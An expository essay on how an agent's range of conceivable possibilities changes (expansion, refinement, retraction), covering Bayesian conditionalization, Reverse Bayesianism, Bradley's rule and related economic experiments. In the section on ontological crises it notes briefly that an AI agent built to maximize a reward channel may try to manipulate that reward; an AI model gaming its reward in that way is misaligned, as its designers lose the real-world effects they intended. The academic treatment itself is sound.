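# Expansion, refinement and reconceptualization: the kinds of change in what an agent can conceive

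## What it means for awareness to change

An agent's awareness is the range of possibilities it can consider when it reasons. An awareness change is any change in that range. It differs from ordinary learning, in which an agent finds out which of the possibilities it already had in mind is true. For example, a doctor learns in the ordinary sense when she uses a blood test to decide between two diagnoses. Her awareness changes when she reads the first description of a new disease, because she then has another diagnosis to consider, whether or not any of her patients has the disease.

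Economists and philosophers have modelled two kinds of awareness change in detail. In an expansion, an agent adds a possibility that is incompatible with all the old ones. In a refinement, it splits an old possibility into finer ones. AI alignment researchers, who try to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, have worried more about a third kind, reconceptualization. In a reconceptualization, an agent describes the same subject matter in new terms, rather than simply keeping, splitting, adding to or dropping its old possibilities. The standard example is the move from a classical to a quantum model of matter.

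### Lack of information and lack of conception

In *Unawareness*, a survey of the economic literature, Schipper (2014) describes unawareness as a lack of conception rather than a lack of information. He compares it with the economist Frank Knight's distinction between risk and ambiguity. Under risk, a decision maker can conceive of every relevant contingency and attach a probability to each. Under ambiguity, she can conceive of them all but has trouble assigning probabilities to them. Under unawareness, some contingencies do not occur to her, so she does not consider how probable they are.

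Unawareness is therefore different from disbelief. In one of Schipper's examples, a firm is worth $100 a share. The owner realizes that a lawsuit might take $20 off that value, but a prospective buyer has never thought of a lawsuit. She may well bid as if none were coming, but she does not believe that none is coming, because the question of whether there will be a lawsuit has not occurred to her. Similarly, Heifetz, Meier and Schipper (2004) prove in *Interactive Unawareness* that, in their formal model, an agent is aware of an event exactly when she is aware of its negation.

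Steele and Stefánsson define unawareness broadly in *Beyond Uncertainty*. An agent is aware of a possibility if she could factor it into the decision at hand without gathering more evidence or reflecting further. Early industrialists were unaware of a global greenhouse effect in this sense, since they had no such concept. Someone who forgets to think about health when she compares careers is also unaware of it. Steele and Stefánsson argue that, where decisions are concerned, the line between lacking a concept and being absent-minded is far from sharp. That seems right for their purpose, though the forgetful person, unlike the industrialists, already has the words for what she left out.

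A single observation can change both information and awareness. Aronowitz, in *The Problem of New Theories*, describes someone who opens the fridge and finds pears. Her confidence that her roommate has been shopping rises from about 0.5 to about 0.8. Then she notices that the pears have leaves and no stickers, and she realizes that her friend Nina, who grows pears, may have made a surprise visit. The rise to 0.8 is ordinary learning, but the thought of Nina changes her awareness, because a visit from Nina was not one of the explanations she had divided her confidence among.

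### Why conditionalization cannot reach a new possibility

Bayesian epistemology, the study of how strongly to believe things and how to revise those beliefs, gives an exact account of ordinary learning.

- A *possibility*, or *state*, is a way the world might be, described as finely as the agent's current concepts allow.
- The *state space* is the set of all possibilities that the agent can represent at a time.
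- A proposition is true in some possibilities and false in others, so it corresponds to the set of possibilities in which it is true. The *algebra of propositions* contains the propositions that the agent entertains, and it is closed under "not", "and" and "or": if A and B are in it, so are not-A, A-and-B and A-or-B.
- A *credence* is a degree of belief between 0 and 1. The credences of the possibilities must sum to 1, and the credence of a proposition is the sum of the credences of the possibilities in it.

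Pettigrew, in *How should your beliefs change when your awareness grows?*, applies these terms to a small case. Someone wonders about the politics of a friend, Jan, and sorts people into liberals, centrists and conservatives. The state space has three members, which yield an algebra of eight propositions (one for each subset). Her credences are 3/12 for liberal, 2/12 for centrist and 7/12 for conservative. Now she learns that Jan is not a conservative. The Bayesian rule for this situation is *conditionalization*. If c is the old credence function and E is the evidence, the new credence in any proposition X is

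c′(X) = c(X & E) / c(E), provided that c(E) is greater than 0.

Here c(E) is 5/12, so liberal goes to 3/5, centrist to 2/5 and conservative to 0. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* breaks the rule into two steps. The agent first sets the probability of every possibility incompatible with the evidence to zero, then multiplies the remaining probabilities by a common factor (here 12/5) so that they sum to 1. Liberal remains one and a half times as probable as centrist.

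Suppose instead that she receives no evidence but acquires the concept of a leftist, meaning someone who is neither liberal, centrist nor conservative. Conditionalization cannot determine what credence she should give to "Jan is a leftist", because the proposition is not among her eight and so c assigns it no prior credence to update.

Treating "leftist" as if it had been on the list all along with credence 0 does not help. The credence of "leftist and E" can be no higher than that of "leftist", so it is also 0, and dividing it by c(E) gives 0 for any evidence E with positive credence. The three old possibilities also have a joint credence of 1, which conditionalization never lowers, so no credence is left for a possibility that excludes all three. Conditionalization could give "leftist" a positive credence only if she had already given it one, which means that she would already have been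 aware of it.

According to Steele and Stefánsson, ordinary learning constrains an agent's credences over a given space of possibilities, whereas awareness growth revises the space. Wenmackers and Romeijn, in *New theory about old evidence*, trace the problem this poses for standard Bayesianism to its implicit assumption that the correct hypothesis is already under consideration. They add a second rule for the arrival of new theories. The best-known rule of this type is Reverse Bayesianism, which keeps the ratios between old credences fixed when awareness grows.

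Economists hit a similar obstacle when they modelled knowledge. Their standard model has a single state space, in which "she knows E" and "she is unaware of E" are themselves events, that is, sets of states. Schipper gives a short proof, based on an observation by Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini, that nobody in such a model can be unaware of anything. It needs only four conditions:

- An agent knows whatever is true in every state.
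- If she is unaware of an event, she does not know it, and she does not know that she does not know it.
- She never knows, of a specific event, that she is unaware of it.
- If she is unaware of an event, she is also unaware of being unaware of it.

If she is unaware of E, she is also unaware of her own unawareness, so she does not know that she does not know that she is unaware of E. But by the condition on specific events, there is no state in which she knows that she is unaware of E. "She does not know that she is unaware of E" is therefore true in every state. Since she knows whatever is true in every state, she does know that she does not know that she is unaware of E, which is a contradiction. Heifetz and his co-authors avoid it by replacing the single state space with a family of spaces, some with richer vocabularies than others.

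*Unintended Consequences* (2026), a paper on agents who revise their causal models, shows that an agent gains little by admitting that her list of models is incomplete. The paper's "introspectively unaware" agent cannot tell which models she is leaving out, so she cannot shift probability onto them. She can guess how likely she is to meet evidence that she cannot explain, and she can put a value on learning something unforeseeable, but she cannot work out what the world would look like afterwards. In the model, she is drawn to the prospect of novelty only when the options she understands promise little.

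### Three literatures and the term "ontological crisis"

According to Schipper, the computer scientists Fagin and Halpern presented the first formal model of awareness in 1988, and Modica and Rustichini brought the subject into economics in the 1990s. Many economists who work on *unawareness* study interaction, such as whether the firm's owner and buyer will trade when each has overlooked something the other has in mind.

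Philosophers came to the subject through the history of science. Glymour in 1980 and Earman in 1992 asked how a Bayesian scientist should treat a theory that nobody had formulated before, and philosophers now discuss this problem under the name *awareness growth*. De Canson (2024), in *The Nature of Awareness Growth*, divides an agent's epistemic state into the propositions she entertains and her confidence in each. For most of the past hundred years, Bayesians have studied the confidence and taken the propositions as given.

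Alignment researchers came to the subject because they were interested in agents' goals, which Steele and Stefánsson explicitly leave aside. The term "ontological crisis" comes from de Blanc's *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011). An agent's *ontology*, in this usage, is the set of objects, properties and states it uses to model the world. A programmer gives the agent a goal by writing a utility function, which assigns each state in the ontology a number for how desirable it is. If the agent later replaces its ontology with a more accurate one, the utility function still refers to the old states and may be undefined for the new ones. The agent then has to resolve this before it can plan. De Blanc's example is an agent whose goal is to hold a region at a certain temperature. The agent understands this as moving atoms, but then adopts a quantum model in which atoms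 are not clearly defined objects.

De Blanc considers avoiding the problem by defining the goal entirely over the agent's inputs, since the set of possible input sequences stays the same whatever the agent comes to believe about their causes. AIXI, Marcus Hutter's theoretical model of a universal agent, does this by maximizing the values that arrive on a reward channel. De Blanc finds the approach unsatisfactory because the people who build an agent care about its effects on the world. The reward is only a proxy for those effects, and the agent may try to manipulate it. But a goal about the world has to be defined using some model of the world, so it may no longer be well defined when the model changes.

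Later writers have used the term more loosely. The Alignment Forum's wiki entry *Ontological Crisis* gives the example of a believer who loses faith in God and finds that her motivations no longer make sense. A crisis in this sense may not involve a change in awareness. If she could always entertain the thought that there is no God, she may simply have come to believe it, while the possibilities she could conceive of stayed the same.

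### Four questions about old and new possibilities

One can classify a change by comparing the state spaces before and after it. The *correspondence* pairs each new possibility with every old possibility that correctly describes it in the old terms. A new possibility "falls under" the old ones it is paired with. One can then sort the cases by asking four questions.

1. Does every new possibility fall under some old one? If not, the change involves an expansion.
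2. Do several new possibilities fall under the same old one? If so, there is refinement.
3. Does every old possibility survive, in the sense that at least one new possibility falls under it? If not, there is a *retraction*.
4. Does each new possibility fall under at most one old one? If not, the facts no longer fix an answer to the old question.

This test is an organizing device of the present text, not an established tool of any of the three literatures, though it generalizes one. Heifetz and his co-authors connect each richer space to a poorer one by a surjective projection, a function that restricts every description in the richer space to the smaller vocabulary. Because the projection is defined on the whole richer space, each new possibility falls under exactly one old one, and because it is surjective, every old possibility has at least one new one under it. Only the number of new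 possibilities under each old one can vary. The test doesn't assume these properties but checks whether they hold in each case.

The table adapts de Canson's running example, in which someone receives a wrapped book and wonders whether it is a novel or poetry. Here, the recipient is a child who also thinks it might be a spell book, whose words work magic when a person reads them aloud. The old state space therefore consists of novel, poetry and spell book. Each row of the table starts again from that list.

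| What changes | Every new possibility under an old one? | Several under the same old one? | Every old one survives? | At most one old one for each? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The child hears of short stories | No | No | Yes | Yes | Expansion |
| The child starts to tell paperbacks from hardbacks | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Refinement |
| The child stops thinking of magic as something a book could have | Yes | No | No | Yes | Retraction |
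| The child hears of novels in verse | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Old question left without a fixed answer |

A collection of short stories is not a novel, poetry or a spell book, so no old description fits it. Paperbacks and hardbacks double the list to six, with two new possibilities under each old one. (De Canson goes on to argue that the short stories are a refinement too, of a catch-all possibility "something else" that was there from the start.)

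Retraction, as in the spell book example, is easy to confuse with ordinary learning. A child who feels the parcel and concludes that it holds no spell book lowers the credence in that possibility to 0 but still has it in mind, and will wonder about it again at the next birthday. A retraction removes the possibility itself from the child's list, and nothing in the new list replaces it.

Novels in verse, such as Pushkin's *Eugene Onegin*, raise a different problem. "Novel" and "poetry" both describe such a book correctly, but the child had assumed that exactly one of the old descriptions would fit. Somebody could now know everything about the book and still have no answer to "Is it a novel or poetry?" Suppose the child gives credence 0.5 to a prose novel, 0.2 to a novel in verse, 0.2 to other poetry and 0.1 to a spell book. In the old terms, novel gets 0.7, poetry 0.4 and spell book 0.1. These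 add up to 1.2, so no credence function on the old space can match them. Similarly, if the child had hoped for a novel and dreaded poetry, the old wish does not determine whether *Eugene Onegin* would be a good present.

In practice, several of these answers often apply to the same change. If every new possibility pairs off with exactly one old one and none is left over, the agent has at most changed its labels. Ordinary learning also preserves this one-to-one pairing, because it changes credences but not the possibilities.

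Applying the test also requires deciding which old descriptions are correct, which the test itself can't settle. A reader who thinks a novel in verse is just a long poem will count the last row as a refinement of poetry, while one who thinks it is neither a novel nor poetry will count it as an expansion.

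## Refinement: splitting old possibilities into finer ones

An agent refines its state space when it begins to distinguish cases it used to lump together. The child who starts to tell paperbacks from hardbacks still wonders whether the present is a novel, poetry or a spell book, and can now also wonder which kind of cover it has.

Formally, a refinement is a function f from the new state space onto the old one. It sends each new possibility to the old possibility it falls under, so "paperback novel" goes to "novel". "Onto" means that every old possibility has at least one new possibility under it. For the change to be a refinement and not a relabelling, at least one old possibility must have more than one new possibility under it.

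The agent keeps all its old propositions. An old proposition A was a set of old possibilities. Its counterpart in the new space is f⁻¹(A), the set of all new possibilities that f sends into A. For example, "the book is a novel" used to be the set {novel} and is now {paperback novel, hardback novel}. The counterparts stand in the same logical relations as the originals, because f⁻¹(not-A) equals not-f⁻¹(A), and likewise for "and" and "or". No two old propositions share a counterpart, because f sends at least one new possibility to each old one. The new algebra therefore contains a complete copy of the old one. De Canson defines refinement as a change in which the agent retains every old proposition and the new propositions split old ones.

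An agent's goals also carry over. If a utility function u assigns a number to each old possibility, then u(f(w)) assigns one to each new possibility w. An agent that wanted poetry can still want it after hearing of prose poems, so de Blanc's problem of undefined goals does not arise here. The agent may also find that it cares about the new distinction. *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (2025) treats the refinement of values and beliefs in a single formalism. It shows that when both players refine their values, a zero-sum game (in which one player's gain is the other's loss) typically becomes one from which both can gain. For instance, two heirs who quarrel over a house may discover that one wants the building and the other the garden.

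### Internal and orthogonal growth

De Canson separates two forms of refinement. In *internal* growth, the new possibilities all fall under a single old one. Suppose someone expects either a novel or a collection of poems, then realizes that poems can be in verse or in prose. She now has three possibilities: novel, verse poems and prose poems. In *orthogonal* growth, the agent acquires a distinction logically independent of the old possibilities, so it splits all of them. If the same person thinks of paperbacks and hardbacks instead, she has four.

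In Pettigrew's political examples, someone who divides liberals into ordoliberals and classical liberals, but does not subdivide centrists or conservatives, undergoes internal growth. Someone who has only sorted people into left and right, and then learns to ask whether they are libertarian or authoritarian, undergoes orthogonal growth.

De Canson describes these as the two ends of a scale, since a new distinction can split one old possibility, all of them, or any number in between. Mahtani (2021), in *Awareness Growth and Dispositional Attitudes*, sets out an example from the philosopher Richard Bradley's book *Decision Theory with a Human Face* (2017), in which tomorrow may be cloudy, rainy, snowy or sunny, and either hot or cold. That makes eight possibilities. If a forecaster starts to think about whether the air will be humid, all eight split and she has sixteen. Distinguishing heavy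 from light rain and snow instead would split only the four rainy and snowy possibilities, giving her twelve.

### A lattice of vocabularies

The model of unawareness by Heifetz and colleagues contains many state spaces, and refinement is the relation between them. Their simplest example has three facts, which we can read as "it is raining", "it is cold" and "it is humid". Each of the eight possible selections of these facts, from none to all three, has its own state space, whose states specify which of the selected facts are true. The space for no facts has a single blank state, the space for all three has eight states, and all the spaces together have 27.

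One space is *more expressive* than another if its states describe situations in a richer vocabulary. For example, the space for rain and cold is more expressive than the space for rain alone. Neither the space for rain and cold nor the space for cold and humidity is more expressive than the other, because each lacks a word that the other has.

The projection from a space to a less expressive one drops part of each state's description. For example, a projection that drops humidity maps both "raining, not cold, humid" and "raining, not cold, not humid" to "raining, not cold". Since the projections are surjective, or "onto", each is a refinement function in the sense above. Heifetz and his co-authors also require the projections to be consistent with one another, so dropping humidity and then cold must give the same result as dropping both at once.

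In this example, every step to a richer space is orthogonal growth, because a new fact can be true or false alongside any combination of the old ones. The general definition also covers internal growth. A projection from {novel, verse poems, prose poems} to {novel, poems} sends two states to "poems" and one to "novel", so it is surjective, as required.

The projections also determine what counts as an event. The event "it is humid" consists of the state "humid" in the poorest space that has the word, plus every state in the richer spaces that projects to it. It contains nine of the 27 states, and "it is not humid" contains another nine. The remaining nine include no information about humidity, and an agent who considers only such states possible is unaware of humidity. A standard model cannot represent this agent, because in it an event and its negation together always cover the whole state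 space.

Heifetz and his co-authors assume that the spaces form a *complete lattice*, so any two spaces have a *join*, the least expressive space that is at least as expressive as both. For example, the join of a space for rain and cold with a space for cold and humidity is the space for all three. The model needs joins even for the word "or". One space may describe rain and another humidity, but "it is raining or it is humid" requires a space that can describe both.

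Joins also give the space an agent moves to when its awareness grows. Schipper (2026), in *Awareness and AGM Belief Revision*, adds awareness growth to the lattice model. His example uses a made-up disease: "You suffer from cuppacupitis or you do not suffer from cuppacupitis." This tautology rules nothing out, but someone who hears it becomes aware of the disease. In Schipper's model, she moves from her old space to the join of that space with the one in which the disease can first be described. If she had knowledge and not mere belief, the states she now considers possible are exactly the finer versions of those she considered possible before.

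A join is a common refinement of two spaces, since one can recover either space from it by forgetting some distinctions. When vocabularies are lists of yes-or-no facts, any two have a common refinement, which is the merged list. For state spaces in general, the lattice model assumes without proof that joins exist, and the move from classical to quantum physics puts that assumption in doubt.

### Karni and Vierø's construction of states

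In the lattice model, the modeller supplies the vocabularies. *Reverse Bayesianism* (Karni and Vierø, 2010) starts from the *acts* a decision maker thinks are open to her and the *consequences* she thinks those acts could have. A state is a function that assigns a consequence to every act, so knowing the true state would remove all her uncertainty about how her options would turn out. With m acts and n consequences there are nᵐ states, so two acts and two consequences give four.

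*Reverse Bayesianism: A Generalization* (Karni, Valenzuela-Stookey and Vierø, 2020) illustrates the construction with an injured athlete. He can take a painkiller or do without it, and he will be ready to compete either next month or not until next year. If we extend the example so that he hears of an operation for his injury, he has a third act with the same two possible consequences. Each of his four states then splits in two, depending on which consequence the operation would have, giving eight.

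| Old state | With the painkiller | Without it | New states, by result of the operation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | next month | next month | 1a: next month; 1b: next year |
| 2 | next month | next year | 2a: next month; 2b: next year |
| 3 | next year | next month | 3a: next month; 3b: next year |
| 4 | next year | next year | 4a: next month; 4b: next year |

The old single state is now an event containing two states. Deleting the entry for the operation recovers the old state. Karni and Vierø use this kind of projection and note its resemblance to those of Heifetz and his co-authors.

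They count several inventions as discoveries of new acts. People knew of electricity and explosions long before Enrico Fermi produced the first artificial self-sustaining nuclear chain reaction in 1942, but he gave them a new way to produce both. Likewise, traders had always made gains and losses, and the invention of options gave them new ways to do so. Discovering a new consequence, by contrast, is an expansion, because it adds states that fall under none of the old ones.

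A new act splits every state that the athlete can conceive of, so among those states it always produces orthogonal growth. But Karni and Vierø also define a smaller space of *feasible* states, those to which the decision maker gives a probability above zero. The athlete is sure that he cannot compete next month without the painkiller, so only states 2 and 4 are feasible for him. If he is also sure that the operation would succeed whenever the painkiller would, he will rule out state 2b. Then only state 4 splits among his feasible states, which is internal growth. The same refinement can therefore be orthogonal among all the states an agent can conceive of and internal among the feasible ones.

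### Bradley's rule for old credences

So far, refinement has concerned only the possibilities. Bradley adds a rule for credences: after a refinement, an agent's credences in the old, coarser propositions should stay the same. In symbols, if c is the old credence function and c′ the new one, then for every old proposition A,

c′(f⁻¹(A)) = c(A).

Mahtani explains the rule with a forecaster who gave credence 0.2 to "cold and cloudy" before she thought about humidity. Once she considers humidity, she should still give 0.2 to "cold and cloudy", divided in some way between "cold, cloudy and humid" and "cold, cloudy and not humid". Bradley's reason is that the agent has only found her categories too crude, which gives her no reason to revise her opinion of the old possibilities. The forecaster has learned nothing about clouds or temperature by considering humidity.

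Karni and Vierø reach the same result from assumptions about choice. Their axiom of projection consistency requires the athlete to rank bets on two new events the same way he ranked the corresponding bets on two old states before he heard of the operation. Given the standard axioms of expected utility, they prove that the ratios between the old states' probabilities stay fixed, which is Reverse Bayesianism. In a refinement, fixed ratios imply fixed probabilities. If the ratios do not change, each old state's new probability is its old one multiplied by a common factor k. The new probabilities sum to 1, as the old ones did, because every new state falls under exactly one old state, which means k is 1.

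Neither version determines how to divide an old credence among the new possibilities. Chakravarty, Kelsey and Teitelbaum (2021), in *Reverse Bayesianism and Act Independence*, work out what more an agent would need to know. Suppose that the athlete gives probability 0.5 each to states 2 and 4, and learns that the operation gets half of all patients back within a month. (He no longer assumes that the operation would succeed whenever the painkiller would.) If the success of the operation is independent of the success of the painkiller, each old state splits in proportion, and the states 2a, 2b, 4a and 4b get 0.25 each. But both treatments may well depend on how bad the injury is. In general, if an old state has probability p, the operation succeeds with probability δ, and the correlation between the two is ρ, then the probability of that old state together with a successful operation is

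δp + ρ√(δ(1 − δ)p(1 − p)).

If the correlation between state 2 and a successful operation is 0.4, state 2a has probability 0.25 + 0.1 = 0.35 and state 2b has probability 0.15. State 4 splits the other way, into 0.15 and 0.35. Each old state still has a total probability of 0.5 in both calculations.

One complication is that a new distinction can make old evidence relevant. Someone who has never thought about humidity may have noticed that her washing had not dried all day. Once humidity occurs to her, she concludes that the air is humid and that rain tomorrow is more likely than she had supposed. Her credence in an old proposition has risen without any new observation. Steele and Stefánsson also use a refinement to argue against a related rule, which they call Awareness Rigidity. A defender of Bradley's rule can reply that the woman first refined her possibilities, which left her credence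 in rain unchanged, and then quickly conditionalized on the wet washing, which raised it. This reply seems fair, but it means that the rule rarely predicts the credences people end up with, because they seldom acquire a distinction without also thinking about what they already know that bears on it.

### Pettigrew's counterexample

Pettigrew argues that a refinement can lead a reasonable agent to change her old credences even though no evidence bears on them. This time, the person wondering about Jan's politics has no idea how common the various positions are, so she gives 1/3 each to liberal, centrist and conservative. Then she learns that liberals divide into ordoliberals and classical liberals. She still has no idea how common any position is, so she now gives 1/4 to each of the four, which raises her credence that Jan is a liberal from 1/3 to 1/2. Pettigrew has her explain that she would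 have divided her credences this way had she known of all four positions from the start. He regards the case as a counterexample to both Bradley's rule and Reverse Bayesianism.

Equal division conflicts with Bradley's rule only when some old possibilities split into more parts than others, as in internal growth. If an agent divides her credence equally among eight kinds of weather and then splits each by humidity, each of the sixteen new possibilities gets 1/16, so each old one keeps its 1/8, as the rule requires. The forecaster who distinguishes heavy from light falls would instead give 1/12 to each of her twelve possibilities, and her credence in rain would rise from 1/4 to 1/3 merely because she now distinguishes two strengths of rain.

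The natural reply is that a prior need not follow the number of categories. The agent could have kept 1/3 for liberal and given 1/6 to each type of liberal. If she counts categories instead, her credences depend on how finely she describes each part of the political spectrum. If she next learns to distinguish five strands of conservatism, she has eight positions, two of them liberal, and her credence that Jan is a liberal falls to 1/4. That credence has gone from 1/3 to 1/2 to 1/4, although she has learned nothing about Jan or about how many people hold each view.

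Pettigrew considers a narrower form of this reply. Perhaps ordoliberals and classical liberals are only subcategories, as lions and jaguars are species within one genus, and the agent should first divide her credence among the main categories. He answers that the standard hierarchy of political positions is no guide to how many people hold them, since getting a position accepted as a main category can be a shrewd political move. That is true, but if the way people divide the political spectrum is no guide to how common each position is, his agent has no better reason for equal credences over a list of four positions than she had over the list of three.

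An agent in Ahn and Ergin's economic model, which Karni and Vierø contrast with their own approach, may behave as Pettigrew's does. In this model, probabilities depend on how finely the agent partitions the possibilities. Each cell has a weight, and its probability is its weight divided by the total. The weights of the parts need not add up to the weight of the whole. For example, if every political position has weight 1, "liberal" has probability 1/3 in a coarse partition of three positions, but splitting it into two types gives them a combined probability of 2/4. Ahn and Ergin designed their theory to capture how people's judgments vary with the description of events, so it doesn't show whether the variation is rational.

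Pettigrew needs to claim only that moving to 1/4 each is permissible, and the agent's having other options does not refute that claim. Anyone who defends Bradley's rule as a requirement on every rational agent has to hold that she was wrong to base her credences on the length of her list, or wrong to keep doing so when the list grew. Schipper notes that Reverse Bayesianism assumes the agent is fully committed to her prior beliefs, even after she finds that the state space behind them was incomplete. That commitment is reasonable if her 1/3 for "liberal" came from an opinion poll, because the poll is as good as it was before she heard of ordoliberals. If the 1/3 came only from counting to three, she has just found out that she miscounted, and Bradley's rule would require her to keep a credence she no longer has a reason for.

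## Expansion: adding possibilities, and whether this is refinement after all

An expansion adds a possibility that none of the old ones covers. For example, someone who expects a wrapped book to be either a novel or poetry might then hear of short stories. De Canson calls this *lateral* growth.

In a refinement, a function sends each new possibility to an old one. In an expansion, that function is undefined for "short stories", which falls under nothing on the old list, so the old algebra does not carry over intact. When the list held only novels and poetry, "not a novel" was true in exactly the same possibilities as "poetry", but now it covers short stories as well. "It is a novel or poetry" used to be true in every possibility and could now be false. Her utility function also assigns no number to short stories, because it was defined only for novels and poetry.

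### The tenant and the landlord

Steele and Stefánsson give the example of a tenant who has heard that her rent may go up. She wonders whether it would be easier to make ends meet if she kept renting or bought a flat. She assumes that her present flat will remain available, either at a higher rent or at the same rent or less. Combined with her two options, that makes four possibilities. Then she realizes that the landlord might sell the flat, which would leave her homeless if she had not bought one. This expansion gives her six possibilities. Next she hears that interest rates may rise, which would affect her only if she bought. Each of the three possibilities in which she buys splits in two, so this refinement gives her nine.

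Their formal criterion starts from *basic propositions*, which contain no "not", "and" or "or". The tenant at first has four, "I keep renting", "I buy", "the rent is higher" and "the rent is the same or lower". A possibility assigns true or false to each of them, and its length is the number it makes true. When the agent ends up with more possibilities, the growth is a pure expansion if none has become longer, and a pure refinement if at least some are longer than the old ones they correspond to. "I keep renting and the flat is sold" has length two, like all the old possibilities, so thinking of a sale is an expansion. "I buy, the rent is higher and interest rates are higher" has length three, so thinking of interest rates is a refinement.

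Steele and Stefánsson add that after a pure refinement the old and new spaces have no possibilities in common. This claim does not fit their example, in which the three possibilities where the agent keeps renting are the same before and after she thinks of interest rates. The criterion of length does not depend on this claim.

The criterion also shows what the tenant had overlooked. Four basic propositions allow sixteen combinations of true and false. She discards twelve as inconsistent because she assumes that exactly one of her options and exactly one of the rent levels will come true. A sale would make one of the discarded combinations true, the one in which she keeps renting and the flat is available neither at a higher rent nor at the same or a lower one.

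### Discovering a new consequence

In Karni and Vierø's construction, where a state assigns a consequence to every act, an expansion occurs when the agent discovers a new consequence. In an example by Karni, Valenzuela-Stookey and Vierø, an injured athlete starts with two acts and two consequences, which give 2² = 4 states. If he realizes that he might never compete again, that adds a third consequence, and there are then 3² = 9 states.

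| State | With the painkiller | Without it | |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | next month | next month | old |
| 2 | next month | next year | old |
| 3 | next year | next month | old |
| 4 | next year | next year | old |
| 5 | next month | never | new |
| 6 | next year | never | new |
| 7 | never | next month | new |
| 8 | never | next year | new |
| 9 | never | never | new |

The discovery of a third act would have split each of the four old states. The new consequence leaves them whole and adds five others, in each of which at least one act ends his career. With m acts, a step from n consequences to n + 1 takes the number of states from nᵐ to (n + 1)ᵐ, so an athlete with three acts would go from 8 states to 27. (In the original example, he learns that the painkiller is addictive, which also rules out one of his old states.)

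### Reverse Bayesianism

The rule that Karni and Vierø derive for credences applies to expansion as well as refinement. Steele and Stefánsson, in *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness*, state it for propositions in general. If A and B are incompatible basic propositions with positive credence, c is the old credence function and c′ the new one, then

c′(A) / c′(B) = c(A) / c(B).

Suppose a forecaster thinks that tomorrow will bring sun, rain or snow, and gives them credences of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1. Then she hears of mist for the first time, and takes it to exclude the other three. The rule requires rain to stay four times as probable as snow. If she gives mist 0.2, the other three share the remaining 0.8 in their old proportions: 0.4 for sun, 0.32 for rain and 0.08 for snow.

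If mist gets credence m, each old credence is multiplied by 1 − m. If she later learned that there would be no mist, conditionalization would divide the three reduced credences by 1 − m and restore their original values. An expansion under this rule is therefore conditionalization run backwards, which explains the rule's name.

Karni and Vierø derive the rule from an axiom about choice, which they call awareness consistency. Before the forecaster hears of mist, she gives snow a probability of 0.1 and rain 0.4, so she should be indifferent between a prize if it snows and a one-in-four chance of the same prize if it rains. The axiom requires her to remain indifferent after she hears of mist, as long as the two bets pay the same if there is mist. She can do that only if she still thinks rain is four times as probable as snow.

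The rule has to exclude negations. If it also fixed the ratio of "rain" to "not rain" at 0.4 to 0.6, then "rain" would have to stay at 0.4, because the two must sum to 1. Likewise, sun would stay at 0.5 and snow at 0.1, leaving no probability for mist.

The rule does not determine m. The forecaster would satisfy it equally well by giving mist 0.001, or by giving it 0.5 and cutting sun, rain and snow to 0.25, 0.2 and 0.05. In a refinement, the old credences limit the new ones, because the parts of an old possibility have to share its credence. An expansion has no such limit, so she has to settle m on other grounds, such as how often mist occurs in places like hers.

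### The surprise party

The rule can fail when a new possibility is evidence about the old ones. In Steele and Stefánsson's counterexample, a man's partner has told him she must work late, but he sees her going into his best friend's house. He becomes convinced the two are having an affair rather than being just warm friends or acquaintances. Another friend then suggests that they may be planning a surprise party for his birthday, which had not occurred to him. He now thinks an affair is less likely, relative to warm friendship, than he did before.

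Suppose he first considers three explanations of the visit: an affair (0.8), warm friends having a chat (0.1), and acquaintances with an errand to settle (0.1). He then gives 0.5 to a fourth, warm friends planning a party, and halves the others to 0.4, 0.05 and 0.05. The three old explanations keep their ratio of 8 to 1 to 1. But "they are warm friends" is true in both the new possibility and one of the old ones, so its credence rises from 0.1 to 0.55. An affair was eight times as probable as warm friendship, but it is now the less probable of the two.

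If the old possibilities keep their ratios, m is the total credence of the new possibilities, and a is the part of m that falls on possibilities where A is true, then

c′(A) = (1 − m)c(A) + a.

The ratio between two old propositions therefore stays fixed only if the new possibilities add to both in that same ratio. In another of Steele and Stefánsson's examples, someone going to the cinema thinks that tonight's film is twice as likely to be in German as in French, and that it is either a thriller or a comedy. If he realizes that it could also be a drama, and thinks a German drama is twice as likely as a French one, the ratio stays the same. In the party example the ratio changes, because warm friends are much more likely to plan a party than acquaintances are.

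Steele and Stefánsson consider two ways of saving the rule. The first says that "they are warm friends" expresses a different proposition once he has thought of a party, so his credence in the old proposition never changed. They regard this as ad hoc, and it would make the rule much less interesting. The second splits the episode into a growth in awareness that obeys the rule and separate learning that changes the ratio. They answer that this learning would be strange and spontaneous. The numbers above support their answer, since the ratio changes in a single step, simply because the two are warm friends in the new possibility.

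A weaker rule survives, which Steele and Stefánsson call Awareness Rigidity. It requires the agent's credences to stay the same on the assumption that one of the old possibilities is true. The suspicious partner obeys it, because if he sets the party aside, his credence in an affair is still 0.8 (0.4/0.5). Steele and Stefánsson reject this rule for refinements, but leave open whether a rational agent could break it in an expansion. They also allow that Reverse Bayesianism may hold in the settings its advocates had in mind. Karni and Vierø's theorem is about the ratios between states, and a new state can't fall inside an old one and make it more probable, as the party does with "warm friends".

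Romanovskiy (2022), in *A-ha, I hadn't thought of that*, agrees that Reverse Bayesianism has exceptions. He compares it to conditionalization, which makes the smallest change in credence that the evidence requires, and argues that it can still be one part of a general procedure for revising credences when awareness grows. This seems sensible. The forecaster has no reason to think that mist favours rain over snow, so she can apply the rule, and she should depart from it only if she finds one.

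### Tests with urns

In *Reverse Bayesianism: Revising Beliefs in Light of Unforeseen Events* (2021), Becker and four other economists report two experiments that tested whether people follow Reverse Bayesianism. Participants earned money for accurate estimates.

The first experiment had 344 participants at two German universities. They watched an assistant draw 20 balls, replacing each one, from an urn that contained 24 balls worth 80 tokens and 36 worth 190. They did not know these numbers. They estimated the probability of each prize and named the lowest price at which they would sell a draw from the urn. The experimenters then brought out a previously hidden second urn, drew a ball to reveal a new prize, and emptied it into the first urn. The second urn held 15 balls, worth 15 tokens each in some sessions and 375 in others. Participants then gave new estimates.

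A complete surprise that also affected people's pay might have counted as deception, so the experimenters used two conditions. In one, they told participants that the original urn contained "two and only two prizes" and gave no hint of a second urn, but the first payment still depended on the original urn. In the other, the new balls affected the first payment, but the experimenters had warned participants that a new kind of ball might be added.

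Participants lowered their estimates for the two old prizes by between 8 and 14 percentage points on average, so they did react to the new balls. But the average ratio between the two estimates changed by less than 0.04 in each of the four groups. The change was statistically significant only in the group with a warning and a high new prize, and it was very small there too. In that group, 61 people shifted the ratio in one direction and 29 in the other.

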